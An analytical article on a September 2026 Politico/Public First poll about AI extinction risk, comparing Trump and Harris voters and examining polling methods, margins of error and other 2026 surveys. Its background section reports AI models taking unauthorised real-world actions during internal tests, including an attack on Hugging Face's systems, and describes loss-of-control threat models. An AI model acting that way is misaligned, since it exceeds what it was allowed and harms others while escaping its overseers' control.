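# Republican and Democratic views of AI extinction risk in the September 2026 Politico/Public First poll

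## The poll and the events around it

On 16 September 2026 the American news outlet Politico released a poll on whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might one day destroy humanity. About two thirds of US adults thought the risk was at least moderate, including majorities of both Donald Trump's and Kamala Harris's 2024 voters, according to *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), an Anadolu news agency report carried by The Express Tribune. Harris voters were more willing than Trump voters to pause AI development.

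Laidlaw (2026), in *Poll*, soon wrote for the conservative outlet The Blaze that both sides feared the same thing but disagreed on what to do about it. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, drew much the same conclusion for the technology site Futurism. If they are right, there may be room for AI laws that voters of both parties would support. A single poll cannot establish the further claim that Republicans and Democrats are moving closer together.

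People who warn that AI could destroy humanity usually mean that developers will build systems far more capable than people, fail to give those systems the aims they intended, and then be unable to stop them. Some are thinking of people using AI to do the damage, for example by making a biological weapon. Most are talking about extinction, though some also include a future in which people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs.

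Public First, which ran the poll, asked how great a risk there is that advanced AI will destroy humanity (the Risk question). The question did not specify how this would happen, so a respondent worried about terrorists using AI and one worried about runaway machines could give the same answer. Two weeks later, in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the computer scientist Brian O'Neill noted that Americans worried much more about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans.

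### The week before the poll

Argument about AI had been building since the summer and was unusually loud in the week before the poll. In July more than 1,300 employees of the leading AI companies signed a letter asking for tools to deliberately slow the automation of AI development. By early September two of those companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, were investigating incidents in which their models had taken unauthorised actions in the real world during internal tests. In the best-known incident, OpenAI's models attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

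On Monday 7 September, Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, Nolan (2026) reports that Coxon accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. Researchers had resigned with similar warnings before, but this time two people still at Anthropic publicly backed parts of what he said. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on making AI systems do what their developers intend, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 percent. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that companies keep building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals.

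Hubinger's figure is high for his field, but not extremely so. Nolan compares it with a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and 10 percent when the question was specifically about losing control of AI. Outlets outside the technology press also covered the story. *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press story on the site of the local television station ABC13 Houston, reported that some developers thought AI could threaten human life by the end of the decade.

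Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) on Saturday, 12 September (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). He gives two reasons for slowing how quickly AI models become more capable. First, AI was increasingly doing the work of building the next generation of AI, which he feared could outpace people's ability to understand and control it. Second, he had concluded from the Hugging Face incident that a more capable group of AI agents, equally out of line with what people wanted, could do catastrophic damage.

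His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei thought parts of this would need government support for legal reasons.
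3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that everyone is complying.

Amodei wrote in his essay that "pacing does not mean halting" training or technical progress. In the poll's other main question, the Pause question, respondents chose between pausing AI development because AI is already "good enough" and continuing it for its benefits. Someone who agreed with Amodei's essay would have found neither answer quite right.

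OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and SpaceX head Elon Musk publicly agreed with Amodei. Leaders at Google also supported a coordinated slowdown, according to Garekar (2026) in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that a commercial race was dangerous but asked why the industry should be trusted to police itself, noting that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

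President Trump replied on Sunday 13 September, the day Public First began its interviews. He told reporters at his golf resort in Ireland that the United States was ahead of China in AI and that he wanted to keep it there, because "whoever wins AI wins." Superville and Tang reported in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) that he accepted there could be some guardrails but named none, and that he blamed unidentified "negative forces" for raising dangers that he said would not happen. MPR News' *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) also reports that he called the dire warnings exaggerated. Garekar attributes this position to Trump's view of AI as mainly a contest with China, with minimal regulation as the way to stay ahead.

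Other politicians differed less. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House of Representatives, wanted "some guardrails, some safety measures" and a meeting with industry leaders, but warned against panic and losing ground to China. Hakeem Jeffries, the leading Democrat in the House, called for decisive action to slow development. Superville and Tang note that neither had a concrete plan. David Sacks, a technology investor who co-chairs a White House advisory council, told the companies that if they did not want superintelligence, they could simply agree not to build it.

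Political scientists call a signal like Trump's or Jeffries's a party cue, because supporters can learn their party's position from it. These cues were so recent that some respondents must have answered before hearing what Trump had said, and many people do not follow the news closely enough to have heard it at all. The Trump voters' answers therefore don't prove that they had weighed the president's view and rejected it. A week of headlines about extinction may also have temporarily raised everybody's fears. Nobody can say how large either effect was without answers to the same question from a few weeks earlier. The argument continued after the poll, and in November Amodei (2026) proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

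### How the poll worked

Public First surveyed 2,064 US adults online from 13 to 15 September and reported a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points, with larger margins for smaller groups.

The Politico poll was conducted online, but its published details do not include how respondents were recruited. Many online polls use an opt-in panel of people who have signed up to take surveys, and the pollster adjusts their answers so that the group resembles the population. A probability-based panel recruits its members by random selection from the whole population, even if they answer online. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses a panel of this kind. Two thousand interviews in three days would be typical of an opt-in panel, so it is safer to assume that the Politico poll used one.

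This adjustment is called weighting. If young men make up a smaller share of the sample than of the country, the pollster counts each young man's answers for a little more. The AP-NORC Center, an American survey centre, weights its sample to match the population on age, gender, region, race and ethnicity, education and 2024 presidential vote (*July 2026 Methodology*, 2026). Public First weighted a British poll it ran for Politico in August by age and gender in combination, by region and by social grade (Walkden, *New Polling for POLITICO*, 2026). The firm presumably did something similar in the United States, but the published details don't include the weights it used there either.

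Weighting corrects only for the traits the pollster weights on. People who join survey panels may be more comfortable with technology than other people of the same age and education, and leaving that difference uncorrected could skew a poll about AI. Having too many Harris voters in the sample would be a smaller problem here, because it would shift the national figure but mostly preserve the comparison between Harris and Trump voters.

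The margin of error is the range within which chance in sampling should move a result 95 times in 100. For a simple random sample of *n* people it is at most about 0.98/√*n*, or 2.2 points for 2,064 people. Public First published the same figure, which suggests that it did not allow for the uncertainty that weighting normally adds. CBS News (2026) gave a margin of 2.7 points for a YouGov survey in May with the same number of respondents, which is what the formula gives for a random sample of about 1,300. HarrisX (2026), like Public First, gave 2.2 points, for a sample of 2,010 adults. Even the larger margin is only a rough guide for an opt-in panel, because the formula assumes random selection and does not account for who chooses to join.

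Comparisons between the parties come from a crosstab, a table of poll answers broken down by group. The margin of error is wider for each group than for the whole sample because each group is smaller. In May, the AP-NORC Center (2026) interviewed 1,117 adults, with a margin of 3.8 points overall, 5.9 for Republicans and 5.8 for Democrats. The difference between two groups is less certain still, because chance can push one group's result up and the other's down. Combining the two party margins in the usual way (the square root of the sum of their squares) gives about 8 points, so a five-point difference between Republicans and Democrats in that survey could easily be due to chance.

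Public First grouped respondents in the Politico poll by whom they voted for in 2024, whereas Annenberg and the AP-NORC Center group people by whether they call themselves Republicans, Democrats or independents. The two groupings overlap heavily, but many independents voted for Trump or Harris. Adults who did not vote in 2024 count towards the poll's national figures but are in neither the Trump group nor the Harris group.

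### Public First and Public First Action

Two organisations with an interest in AI use the name Public First, and the difference bears on how far to trust the poll.

Public First, which conducted the poll, is a research and strategy consultancy. Its *How We Help Clients* describes a London headquarters, a Washington office, membership of the British Polling Council, and a partnership with Politico for regular polling in the US and UK. The firm's chief executive, Rachel Wolf, co-wrote the Conservative Party's manifesto for the 2019 British election. Public First calls itself independent, though its clients include Google and Meta, both of which develop AI, according to a staff biography. Such work is ordinary for a consultancy, and there is no indication that either company was involved in the Politico poll.

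Public First Action is an American nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards. Former members of Congress Brad Carson, an Oklahoma Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican, founded it. By the end of June 2026 it had raised over $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). It has ties to three political action committees: one backs Republicans, one backs Democrats and one works with both. Much of its money comes from Anthropic, which said in July that it had given $40 million in total and that the group could spend this only on public education and policy, not on electing candidates (Anthropic, 2026). The group does not have to name its donors, and as of April Anthropic was the only one it had disclosed, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

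The two are easy to confuse because the American network's lead committee is also named Public First, as [citation needed]'s *Public First* sets out, and it shares polls with journalists. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race* refers to the American group when it mentions "polling from Public First" in a New York congressional primary.

There is no known evidence that the pollster, Public First, is connected to the campaign group Public First Action. If the two were the same, Anthropic would have funded the organization behind a poll about fears that Anthropic's own staff had been voicing all week. The London firm does not mention Public First Action in its descriptions of itself, and it does not list Carson or Stewart among its leaders. Neither organization has publicly denied a connection, but coincidence is the most likely explanation, since the name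 is a fairly obvious one for people who work on public opinion or public policy.

### Overlap and convergence

The claim that Republicans and Democrats agree about AI can mean two things. *Overlap* means that majorities of both groups give the same answer at one moment. *Convergence* means that the partisan gap, the difference in percentage points between the two groups' answers to the same question, shrinks over time. A single poll can show overlap but not convergence, which requires at least two measurements, preferably with the same wording.

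Overlap and convergence can each happen without the other. If the shares of two parties who fear some outcome rise from 55 and 60 percent to 60 and 75, majorities of both still share the fear, but the gap has tripled. If the shares go from 10 and 40 percent to 35 and 45, the parties have converged, but neither has a majority. A gap can also close because the more worried side becomes less worried, which would make it harder to build an alliance on shared alarm. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows a gap widening in real polling, from three points between liberals and conservatives in 2023 to seventeen in 2026.

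The coverage of the Politico poll blurs the distinction between current opinion and change in opinion a little. Laidlaw's remark that the divide is "closer than you'd think" describes the size of the gap, but a hurried reader could take it to mean that the gap is closing. The "now" in Landymore's title implies a change in public feeling that a single survey cannot measure.

Convergence between the parties is also harder to detect. In a survey like the AP-NORC Center's, the gap between Republicans and Democrats has a margin of error of about 8 points, and the change in that gap between two such surveys has a margin of about 12. The parties could therefore appear to have moved ten points closer together because of sampling differences alone.

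## How Trump and Harris voters answered

On the Risk question, 17 percent of all adults chose "almost certain", 20 percent called the risk significant and 26 percent called it moderate, The Express Tribune reports. In total, 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk. Some outlets rounded this up to two thirds, which slightly overstates it. Another 22 percent thought the risk was very small or nonexistent, and the remaining 15 percent presumably didn't know or chose something in between.

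Seventy percent of Harris voters and 60 percent of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk of extinction from AI. Landymore reports that the two groups were about equally likely to choose the most alarmed answer, "almost certain."

On the Pause question, 48 percent of adults wanted a pause to reduce the risks, 31 percent wanted development to continue and 21 percent chose neither. Harris voters favoured a pause by 58 percent to 28, and Trump voters by 44 to 40.

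Public First also asked whether AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill everyone believe their warnings. About half of adults thought they did, while 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing meant to make AI products seem more powerful or important.

| Answer (percent) | All adults | Harris voters | Trump voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 17 | about equal | about equal |
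| Significant risk | 20 | – | – |
| Moderate risk | 26 | – | – |
| *At least moderate (sum of the above)* | 63 | 70 | 60 |
| Very small or no risk | 22 | – | – |
| Pause AI development | 48 | 58 | 44 |
| Continue AI development | 31 | 28 | 40 |
| AI leaders believe their warnings | about 50 | – | – |
| AI leaders' warnings are marketing | 26 | – | – |

*A dash marks a result that neither Landymore nor The Express Tribune breaks down by vote.*

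Laidlaw and Landymore both claim that the two sides agree about the danger ("have the same fear", in Laidlaw's subheading) but disagree about the remedy ("split on how to tackle it", in Landymore's words). The poll partly supports both claims, but less than either article suggests.

### Is it the same fear?

People answering the Risk question were judging a risk, but most of the coverage reported their judgements as emotions. Both the progressive outlet Common Dreams and the conservative Blaze did this. Common Dreams used the headline *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (Common Dreams, 2026). Landymore's title describes the majority of Americans as "terrified". Some of them may well be, but people can think a risk is moderate and hardly ever worry about it, as most drivers do.

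It's also hard to know what people meant by "moderate", because the answers had no numbers attached. Someone who agreed with the typical machine learning researcher's estimate of 5 percent might reasonably call the risk very small, because extinction probably won't happen, or significant, because 5 percent is a high chance of everyone dying. Two people who both said "moderate" could also disagree greatly about the odds. The poll can't rule out that some of the gap between Trump voters and Harris voters comes from using these words differently.

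The majorities also depend on counting "moderate" as seeing the risk. Without it, the national figure falls from 63 percent to 37. Neither Landymore nor The Express Tribune gives that stricter figure by vote, but Laidlaw reports that "moderate" was the most common answer among both Trump and Harris voters. If so, it must account for at least a third of the 60 percent of Trump voters who saw at least a moderate risk, since that figure combines three answers. At least 20 percent of Trump voters therefore chose "moderate", and at most 40 percent chose "significant" or "almost certain". By the same reasoning, at most 47 percent of Harris voters chose either of those stronger answers, so neither group had a majority for anything above "moderate".

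Trump and Harris voters both see the extinction risk from AI as at least moderate, but a headline saying that both groups are terrified would be inaccurate.

The even split on "almost certain" is the best evidence for Laidlaw's subheading, because that answer sounds most like fear. The 10-point gap therefore comes almost entirely from people who called the risk significant or moderate. Careless answers could explain some of the evenness, though. Some people who take online surveys click on answers without reading them, and because this is unrelated to their politics, it would add about the same number of "almost certain" answers to each group. Some pollsters try to catch these people with attention checks, which are questions with an obvious right answer. Careless clicking is unlikely to account for all 17 percent, but it could account for some.

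Landymore also writes that the public is largely "buying what AI leaders are saying". The sincerity question doesn't quite support this. Only about half of adults thought the leaders believed their own warnings, and people can think the leaders are sincere but wrong. The public's concern also doesn't seem to depend entirely on trusting these leaders. If 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk and only about 50 percent thought the leaders were sincere, then at least about 13 percent saw the risk without being convinced that the leaders meant what they said.

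### Voters are not parties

Laidlaw calls the two groups Republicans and Democrats, but Public First grouped people by their 2024 vote. The difference is easy to see in another online poll, which the AI Policy Institute, an American think tank, ran in June. AIPI's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) divide 1,007 likely voters both ways:

| | Republican side | Democratic side | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
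| By 2024 vote | 368 Trump voters | 394 Harris voters | 245 who didn't vote or chose someone else |
| By party identification | 339 Republicans | 362 Democrats | 305 independents |

At least 29 of the 368 Trump voters in that sample were not Republicans, and at least 32 of the 394 Harris voters were not Democrats. These minimums assume that every Republican voted for Trump and every Democrat voted for Harris. The true numbers are surely higher, since some Republicans and Democrats don't vote or vote for the other side.

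Grouping people by vote rather than by party could make the partisan gap look smaller or larger. Independents who voted for Trump may care less about what he says than loyal Republicans do, which would pull Trump voters towards the national average and shrink the gap. But Republicans who disliked Trump enough to vote for Harris count as Harris voters, which could widen it. The difference is probably a few points at most, but that still matters when the gap is only 10 points.

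Some people also say they voted when they didn't, and some who regret their choice report a different one. Pew Research Center (2025) checks whether its respondents voted by using voter files, commercial lists built from official records of who turned out. There is no sign that Public First did the same. If some of its "Trump voters" and "Harris voters" never voted, both groups will look a little more like the rest of the country, and so more like each other.

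The published figures also allow a rough estimate of the views of adults who voted for neither candidate, because the national result is an average of all three groups. If the poll included 750 Trump voters, 750 Harris voters and 564 other adults, about 58 percent of the other adults saw at least a moderate risk. About 40 percent of them wanted a pause, 23 percent wanted to continue, and 37 percent chose neither option, compared with about 15 percent of Trump and Harris voters.

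These estimates are rough because they depend on rounded published numbers and assumed group sizes. If each group had 600 people, the share choosing neither would fall to about 29 percent, which is still about twice the share among voters. The people left out of the partisan comparison are therefore slightly less worried about AI than Harris voters and much less sure than either group what to do about it.

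### Could the gaps be due to chance?

Neither Landymore nor The Express Tribune reports how many Trump and Harris voters Public First interviewed. AIPI's proportions would give about 750 Trump voters and 810 Harris voters in a sample of 2,064. But AIPI interviewed likely voters, whereas Public First sampled all adults, and Trump and Harris each won votes from a little under 30 percent of American adults. A sample that matched the adult population would have about 600 of each. The figures below assume 750 per group, which is probably high and so makes the poll look slightly more precise than it was.

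For a group of *n* people in which a share *p* gives some answer, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 750 people in each group, this is about 3.3 points for the 70 percent of Harris voters who saw at least a moderate risk and 3.5 points for the 60 percent of Trump voters who did. The margin for the gap between them is the square root of the sum of the squares of these two margins, or about 5 points, so the gap on the Risk question is 10 points, give or take 5. By the same calculation, the gap in the share who wanted a pause is 14 points, give or take 5.

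Weighting makes the real margins of error somewhat wider. In the AP-NORC Center's May survey, the published margins for 412 Republicans and 486 Democrats are between a fifth and a third wider than the 4.8 and 4.4 points that the simple formula gives. AIPI's published margin of 4.2 points for its whole sample is more than a third wider than the formula gives. If weighting widened the Politico poll's margins by the same proportion as AIPI's, and each group had only 600 people, the margin on the risk gap would be about 7 points.

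Even then, the 10-point gap would be larger than its margin, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the difference between Trump and Harris voters on either question. The true gap on the Risk question could quite possibly be 5 points, or 15. The majorities are more certain. Sixty percent of Trump voters is far enough above half that neither weighting nor a smaller group would put that majority in doubt.

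The arguments in both articles also depend on the two sides disagreeing more about the remedy than about the danger. Landymore says this directly, describing "only slight variation" between the groups on risk and "more divergence" on pausing. But the gap is 10 points on risk and 14 on pausing, a difference of only 4 points.

The margin of error on that difference is probably 5 or 6 points. It would be about 7 if people's answers to the two questions were unrelated, but the same people answered both, and those who see a risk are presumably more likely to want a pause. A sample that happened to include too many worried Harris voters would therefore raise both gaps, so the error partly cancels when one gap is subtracted from the other. The margin would fall to 3.5 only if everyone who wanted a pause also saw at least a moderate risk, and weighting would raise it back above 4.

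Rounding adds to the uncertainty, because each of the four percentages could be off by up to half a point. The 4-point difference between the gaps could therefore be anywhere from 2 to 6 points, before accounting for sampling error. The poll is consistent with the two groups being further apart on pausing than on risk, but also with their being equally far apart on both. It would be just as reasonable to describe both the 10-point gap on risk and the 14-point gap on pausing as moderate.

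### A near tie against two to one

The claim about the remedy has more support when judged by which option leads within each group. Harris voters favored a pause over continuing by 30 points, or about two to one. Among Trump voters, a pause led by only 4 points. The margin of error on that lead is between 6 and 7 points even before weighting, so the poll doesn't show whether more Trump voters want to pause or to continue.

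Most Harris voters favour a pause. Trump voters are divided, with slightly more in favour than opposed, 16 percent choosing neither, and no majority on either side. The two groups therefore differ, but they do not have opposing majorities, although the phrase "split on how to tackle it" may suggest that they do. A politician who supported a pause would please most Harris voters, and would please about as many Trump voters as they annoyed.

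A journalist could make the disagreement look larger by subtracting the "continue" share from the "pause" share in each group. This net balance is +30 for Harris voters and +4 for Trump voters, a gap of 26 points, which is nearly double the 14-point gap in support for a pause. The gap is larger because the net balance counts the disagreement twice, adding the 14 points by which Harris voters are more likely to want a pause to the 12 points by which they are less likely to want to continue.

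The 26-point gap on pausing is a difference in net balances, so it can't be compared directly with the 10-point gap on risk, which is a difference in a single share. A fair comparison needs a net balance for the Risk question too, such as the share who saw at least a moderate risk minus the share who saw a very small risk or none. For all adults, this is 63 minus 22, or +41.

The equivalent balance for each group can only be estimated, because neither Landymore nor The Express Tribune reports how many Trump or Harris voters chose "very small" or "none". Nationally, 37 percent of respondents did not see at least a moderate risk, including 22 percent who gave one of those two answers. If the same 22-to-37 ratio held in both groups, the balance would be about +52 among Harris voters and +36 among Trump voters.

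| Measure | Harris voters | Trump voters | Gap (points) | Margin of error on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least moderate risk | 70% | 60% | 10 | about 5 |
| Pause | 58% | 44% | 14 | about 5 |
| Continue | 28% | 40% | 12 | about 5 |
| Net balance on risk (estimate) | +52 | +36 | 16 | about 8 |
| Net balance on pausing | +30 | +4 | 26 | about 9 |

*Margins assume 750 people in each group and make no allowance for weighting.*

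Measured this way, Trump and Harris voters are 16 points apart on the danger and 26 points apart on the remedy. The difference between those gaps is 10 points, up from 4 with the previous measure, but its margin of error has also grown and could be as much as 12 points. Changing the measure therefore adds no new evidence that the remedy divides voters more than the danger does.

The Pause question also left out the option of slowing down, which may be what most people want. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans would like to slow AI development but not stop it. People with that view had to pick the nearer answer or choose neither. If Trump voters who wanted a slowdown tended to pick "continue" and Harris voters who wanted one tended to pick "pause", the question would make the two groups look more divided than they are.

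### Do the people who see the risk want the pause?

"Same fear, different remedy" suggests that many Trump voters think AI might destroy humanity but would carry on developing it anyway. The totals don't show how many such people there are, because they don't break down answers to the Pause question by answers to the Risk question.

Sixty percent of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk and 44 percent wanted a pause. Those figures add up to 104 percent, so at least 4 percent of Trump voters must have held both views, and at most 44 percent could have. Among Harris voters, 70 percent saw at least a moderate risk and 58 percent wanted a pause, so between 28 and 58 percent held both views.

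These ranges are very wide. At the bottom of the Trump voters' range, nearly everyone who wants a pause thinks the risk of extinction is small and has some other reason for wanting one, while at the top, no one who wants a pause thinks the risk is small. The true figure is surely much closer to the top, because people who think AI might destroy humanity have an obvious reason to want it paused. But some people will want a pause without believing in extinction, since the question referred to reducing risks in general, which could include job losses or fraud.

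The ranges also overlap, so Trump voters who both see the risk and want a pause could be as common as Harris voters who do. Between 7 and 73 percent of worried Trump voters wanted a pause, compared with 40 to 83 percent of worried Harris voters, so worried Trump voters could even be more likely to want one.

Fewer Trump voters see the risk, but that probably doesn't fully explain why they are less keen on a pause. If it did, there would be no separate disagreement about the remedy, which would support the press reading. If everyone who saw at least a moderate risk wanted a pause and nobody else did, the 10-point gap on risk would produce a 10-point gap on pausing, but the actual gap is 14 points. Any weaker link between risk and pausing would produce a gap smaller than 10 points.

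A more realistic example makes the point better. Suppose that in both groups, people who see the risk are 40 points more likely to want a pause than people who don't. To match the published totals, the figures would have to be roughly these:

| Share wanting a pause | Harris voters | Trump voters |
|---|---|---|
| Among those who see at least a moderate risk | 70% | 60% |
| Among everyone else | 30% | 20% |
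| Overall | 58% | 44% |

In this example, only 4 points of the 14-point gap come from the difference in how many people see the risk. The other 10 come from Harris voters being more likely to support a pause than Trump voters who gave the same kind of answer about risk. With 750 people in each group, the margin of error on those 10 points is about 5, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. The 40-point figure is made up, but any figure much below 100 leads to a similar conclusion.

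Something besides disagreement about the danger probably separates Trump and Harris voters on pausing, even though the gap on pausing isn't clearly larger than the gap on risk. A disagreement about a danger usually produces a smaller disagreement about a remedy, because many worried people oppose any given remedy and many unworried people support it. If Trump and Harris voters disagreed only about the danger, the gap on pausing should have been well below 10 points, which it wasn't. Part of the difference could be that worried Harris voters are more worried than worried Trump voters, since "at least moderate" covers both "moderate" and "significant" and the two groups may have divided differently between them.

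Another part of the explanation could be China. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026), published on the news site Political Wire, quotes a second Politico article about the same poll. The Politico article reports that many respondents, and Trump's voters in particular, prioritized staying ahead of China and other countries. Respondents as a whole were split on whether it would be acceptable to slow down, and perhaps fall behind, to reduce the risk from AI.

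This is the poll's most direct evidence that some people see the danger and would accept it anyway. Goddard's headline claims more than the passages he quotes support. They show that Trump voters care more about the lead over other countries, but give no figures by vote. To show that fear of China causes the disagreement, Public First would have had to ask the same people (or two random halves of the sample) about a pause that China joined and a pause that it didn't. The Pause question, as reported, doesn't mention other countries. A Trump voter who chose "continue" because he imagined America stopping alone might have answered differently if he had imagined every country stopping.

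## What other 2026 polls found about the threat to humanity

Other American polls in 2026 also asked about AI harming or ending humanity, and their results varied widely. On 30 September, Quinnipiac University Poll reported that 73 percent of adults were concerned about AI threatening human survival, 10 points more than saw at least a moderate risk in the Politico poll two weeks earlier. But in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reported that only 27 percent of 3,008 registered voters surveyed in late May and early June thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct.

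Some people probably became more worried over the summer, but a rise of 46 points in four months is hard to believe. Most of the difference between the polls comes from their questions, which also affect whether Republicans and Democrats appear to agree.

### Human survival and who would threaten it

Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were that "future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival". Thirty-eight percent were very concerned, 35 percent somewhat concerned, 14 percent not so concerned and 11 percent not concerned at all.

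Quinnipiac University Poll usually finds respondents by random digit dialling, calling randomly generated phone numbers so that nearly anyone with a phone could get a call. In May, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) used this method, with live interviewers, to survey 1,316 adults, with a margin of error of 3.4 points after allowing for weighting. If the September poll used a similar method, it avoids the main weakness of an opt-in panel, though many people don't answer pollsters' calls.

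Most Republicans were very probably concerned, although the 73 percent is a national figure. If three in ten adults are Republicans and only half of them were concerned, about 83 percent of everyone else would have to be concerned to produce a total of 73. That would put Republicans 33 points below the rest of the country, a far wider gap than the 10 points between Harris and Trump voters on the Risk question. The size of the partisan gap can't be worked out from the national figure, since a total of 73 percent is consistent with no gap or with one of 20 points.

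Quinnipiac also asked which worried people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so. Fifty-two percent chose humans and 33 percent chose autonomous agents. Another 2 percent volunteered that neither would happen, and 12 percent had no opinion.

Seventy-three percent of adults were concerned about survival and only 33 percent worried more about autonomous agents, so at least 40 percent were concerned about survival but did not worry more about autonomous agents. Many of them may have been thinking of a terrorist or a hostile government with a very capable AI model. The Risk question's results probably include many people like this too.

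CBS News reported on 18 September that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. This is compatible with the Quinnipiac results, because someone can have that worry and still think that human misuse is the bigger problem.

The CBS question also covered harms less severe than extinction. For example, an AI agent that emptied people's bank accounts without instructions would harm people without threatening humanity's survival. YouGov weighted CBS News's May survey on AI by gender, age, race, education and 2024 presidential vote, and presumably weighted the September survey in much the same way.

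### Risk to society

The parties agreed most closely in a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey of 2,519 adults. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence*, asked respondents how risky they thought AI would be for society, for the average American and for themselves. On the risk to society, 84 percent of Republicans, 85 percent of Democrats and 87 percent of independents answered "somewhat risky", "mostly risky" or "very risky", rather than "mostly not risky" or "not at all risky".

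Risks to society can include much more than extinction, though. Before the questions, respondents read a description of AI that mentioned self-driving cars, face recognition, film recommendations, medicine, the military and policing. A respondent worried about unemployment or faked videos could answer "very risky" without thinking about extinction.

Eom and colleagues published the survey in June 2026, but the interviews took place online from 7 to 16 October 2025, before the incidents and resignations of summer 2026. The survey is evidence that the parties agreed about AI's risks in general at that time, but their views could have diverged since.

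The majorities depend on counting "somewhat risky", which 37 percent of respondents chose. Without it, the shares are still similar across the groups but fall short of a majority, at 47 percent of Republicans, 49 percent of Democrats and just under 50 percent of independents.

Respondents also rated AI's benefits to society on a similar scale, and 75 percent called it at least somewhat beneficial. Since 86 percent of respondents called it at least somewhat risky, at least 60 percent must have said both. A journalist could therefore accurately report either that a large majority sees AI as a risk or that a large majority sees it as a benefit.

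The parties also agree about the benefits. In the survey's detailed table, 75.6 percent of Republicans see AI as beneficial, almost the same share as Democrats. The summary lists 84.2 percent for Republicans, but this is probably a copying mistake, because 84.2 percent is also the Republican figure for risk.

### One table for ten results

A few more polls help show how wording affects responses. In March, YouGov asked how concerned people were that "a technology" would end the human race, without naming AI. In September, it asked how serious the risks of AI are, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether AI's impact on the United States over the next ten years would be positive or negative. The AP-NORC Center asked in its October poll whether AI was developing too fast, according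 to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

| Poll | Interviews | Subject of the question | Answers counted | All | Democrats | Republicans | All, without the mildest answer counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eom and colleagues | 7–16 October 2025, 2,519 adults, online | Risk to society | At least somewhat risky | 86 | 85 | 84 | 49 |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 September 2026, adults, probably by phone | Future AI could threaten human survival | Very or somewhat concerned | 73 | – | – | 38 |
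| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September 2026, 2,064 adults, online | Advanced AI will destroy humanity | At least a moderate risk | 63 | 70* | 60* | 37 |
| CBS News | Published 18 September 2026 | AI models will act on their own to harm people | Worried | Most | – | – | – |
| YouGov | March 2026 | A technology will end the human race | Very or somewhat concerned | 41 | 46 | 37 | 14 |
| Jain | 29 May–3 June 2026, 3,008 registered voters | AI will make humanity extinct | Likely | 27 | – | – | – |
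| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 16 June–19 July 2026, 1,320 adults, probability-based panel | AI's impact on the country | Negative | 39 | 41 | 36 | 21 |
| YouGov | 18–21 September 2026, probably an opt-in panel | The risks of AI | Very serious | – | 53 | 29 | – |
| Fortune, on AP-NORC | October 2026, adults | Speed of AI development | Too fast | 64 | About 75 | About 50 | – |
| Fortune, on AP-NORC | October 2026, adults | Government keeping AI under human control | Extremely or very important | About 80 | Most | Most | – |

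*All figures are percentages. An asterisk marks Harris and Trump voters rather than Democrats and Republicans. A dash means there is no figure to compare.*

### Could, will and likely

The wording probably makes a big difference to the results. Quinnipiac's question includes "could", "potentially" and "threaten", so people could agree with it while thinking that extinction is very improbable. The Risk question was about AI actually destroying humanity, and fewer people gave the worried answer. Jain's figure, which includes only people who thought extinction was likely, is lower still.

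A 2023 AIPI poll fits this pattern. In it, 76 percent of voters said AI could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race, close to the 73 percent Quinnipiac found three years later. In April 2023, 46 percent of adults told YouGov they were concerned that AI would end the human race.

These results are consistent with each other. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent could truthfully say that AI could threaten human survival, that the risk is at least moderate, that they are somewhat concerned, and that extinction isn't likely. That person would be counted in three of the headline totals but not in the fourth.

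### What a middle option does

The table's last column shows how much each total depends on its mildest answer. Leaving out "somewhat concerned" lowers Quinnipiac's figure from 73 percent to 38 percent, and leaving out "somewhat risky" lowers the Wisconsin figure from 86 percent to 49 percent. The Politico poll's total also drops without "moderate", and none of the three totals is still a majority once the mildest answer is removed.

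Some people who choose a middle option think the risk is moderate. Others haven't thought about it much and pick the answer that seems safest, and a few just want to finish the survey. A pollster who adds the middle option to the worried answers counts all of them as worried. Adding it to the unworried answers would be just as arbitrary, and the Politico poll would then show that most Americans think the risk is moderate at most or aren't sure.

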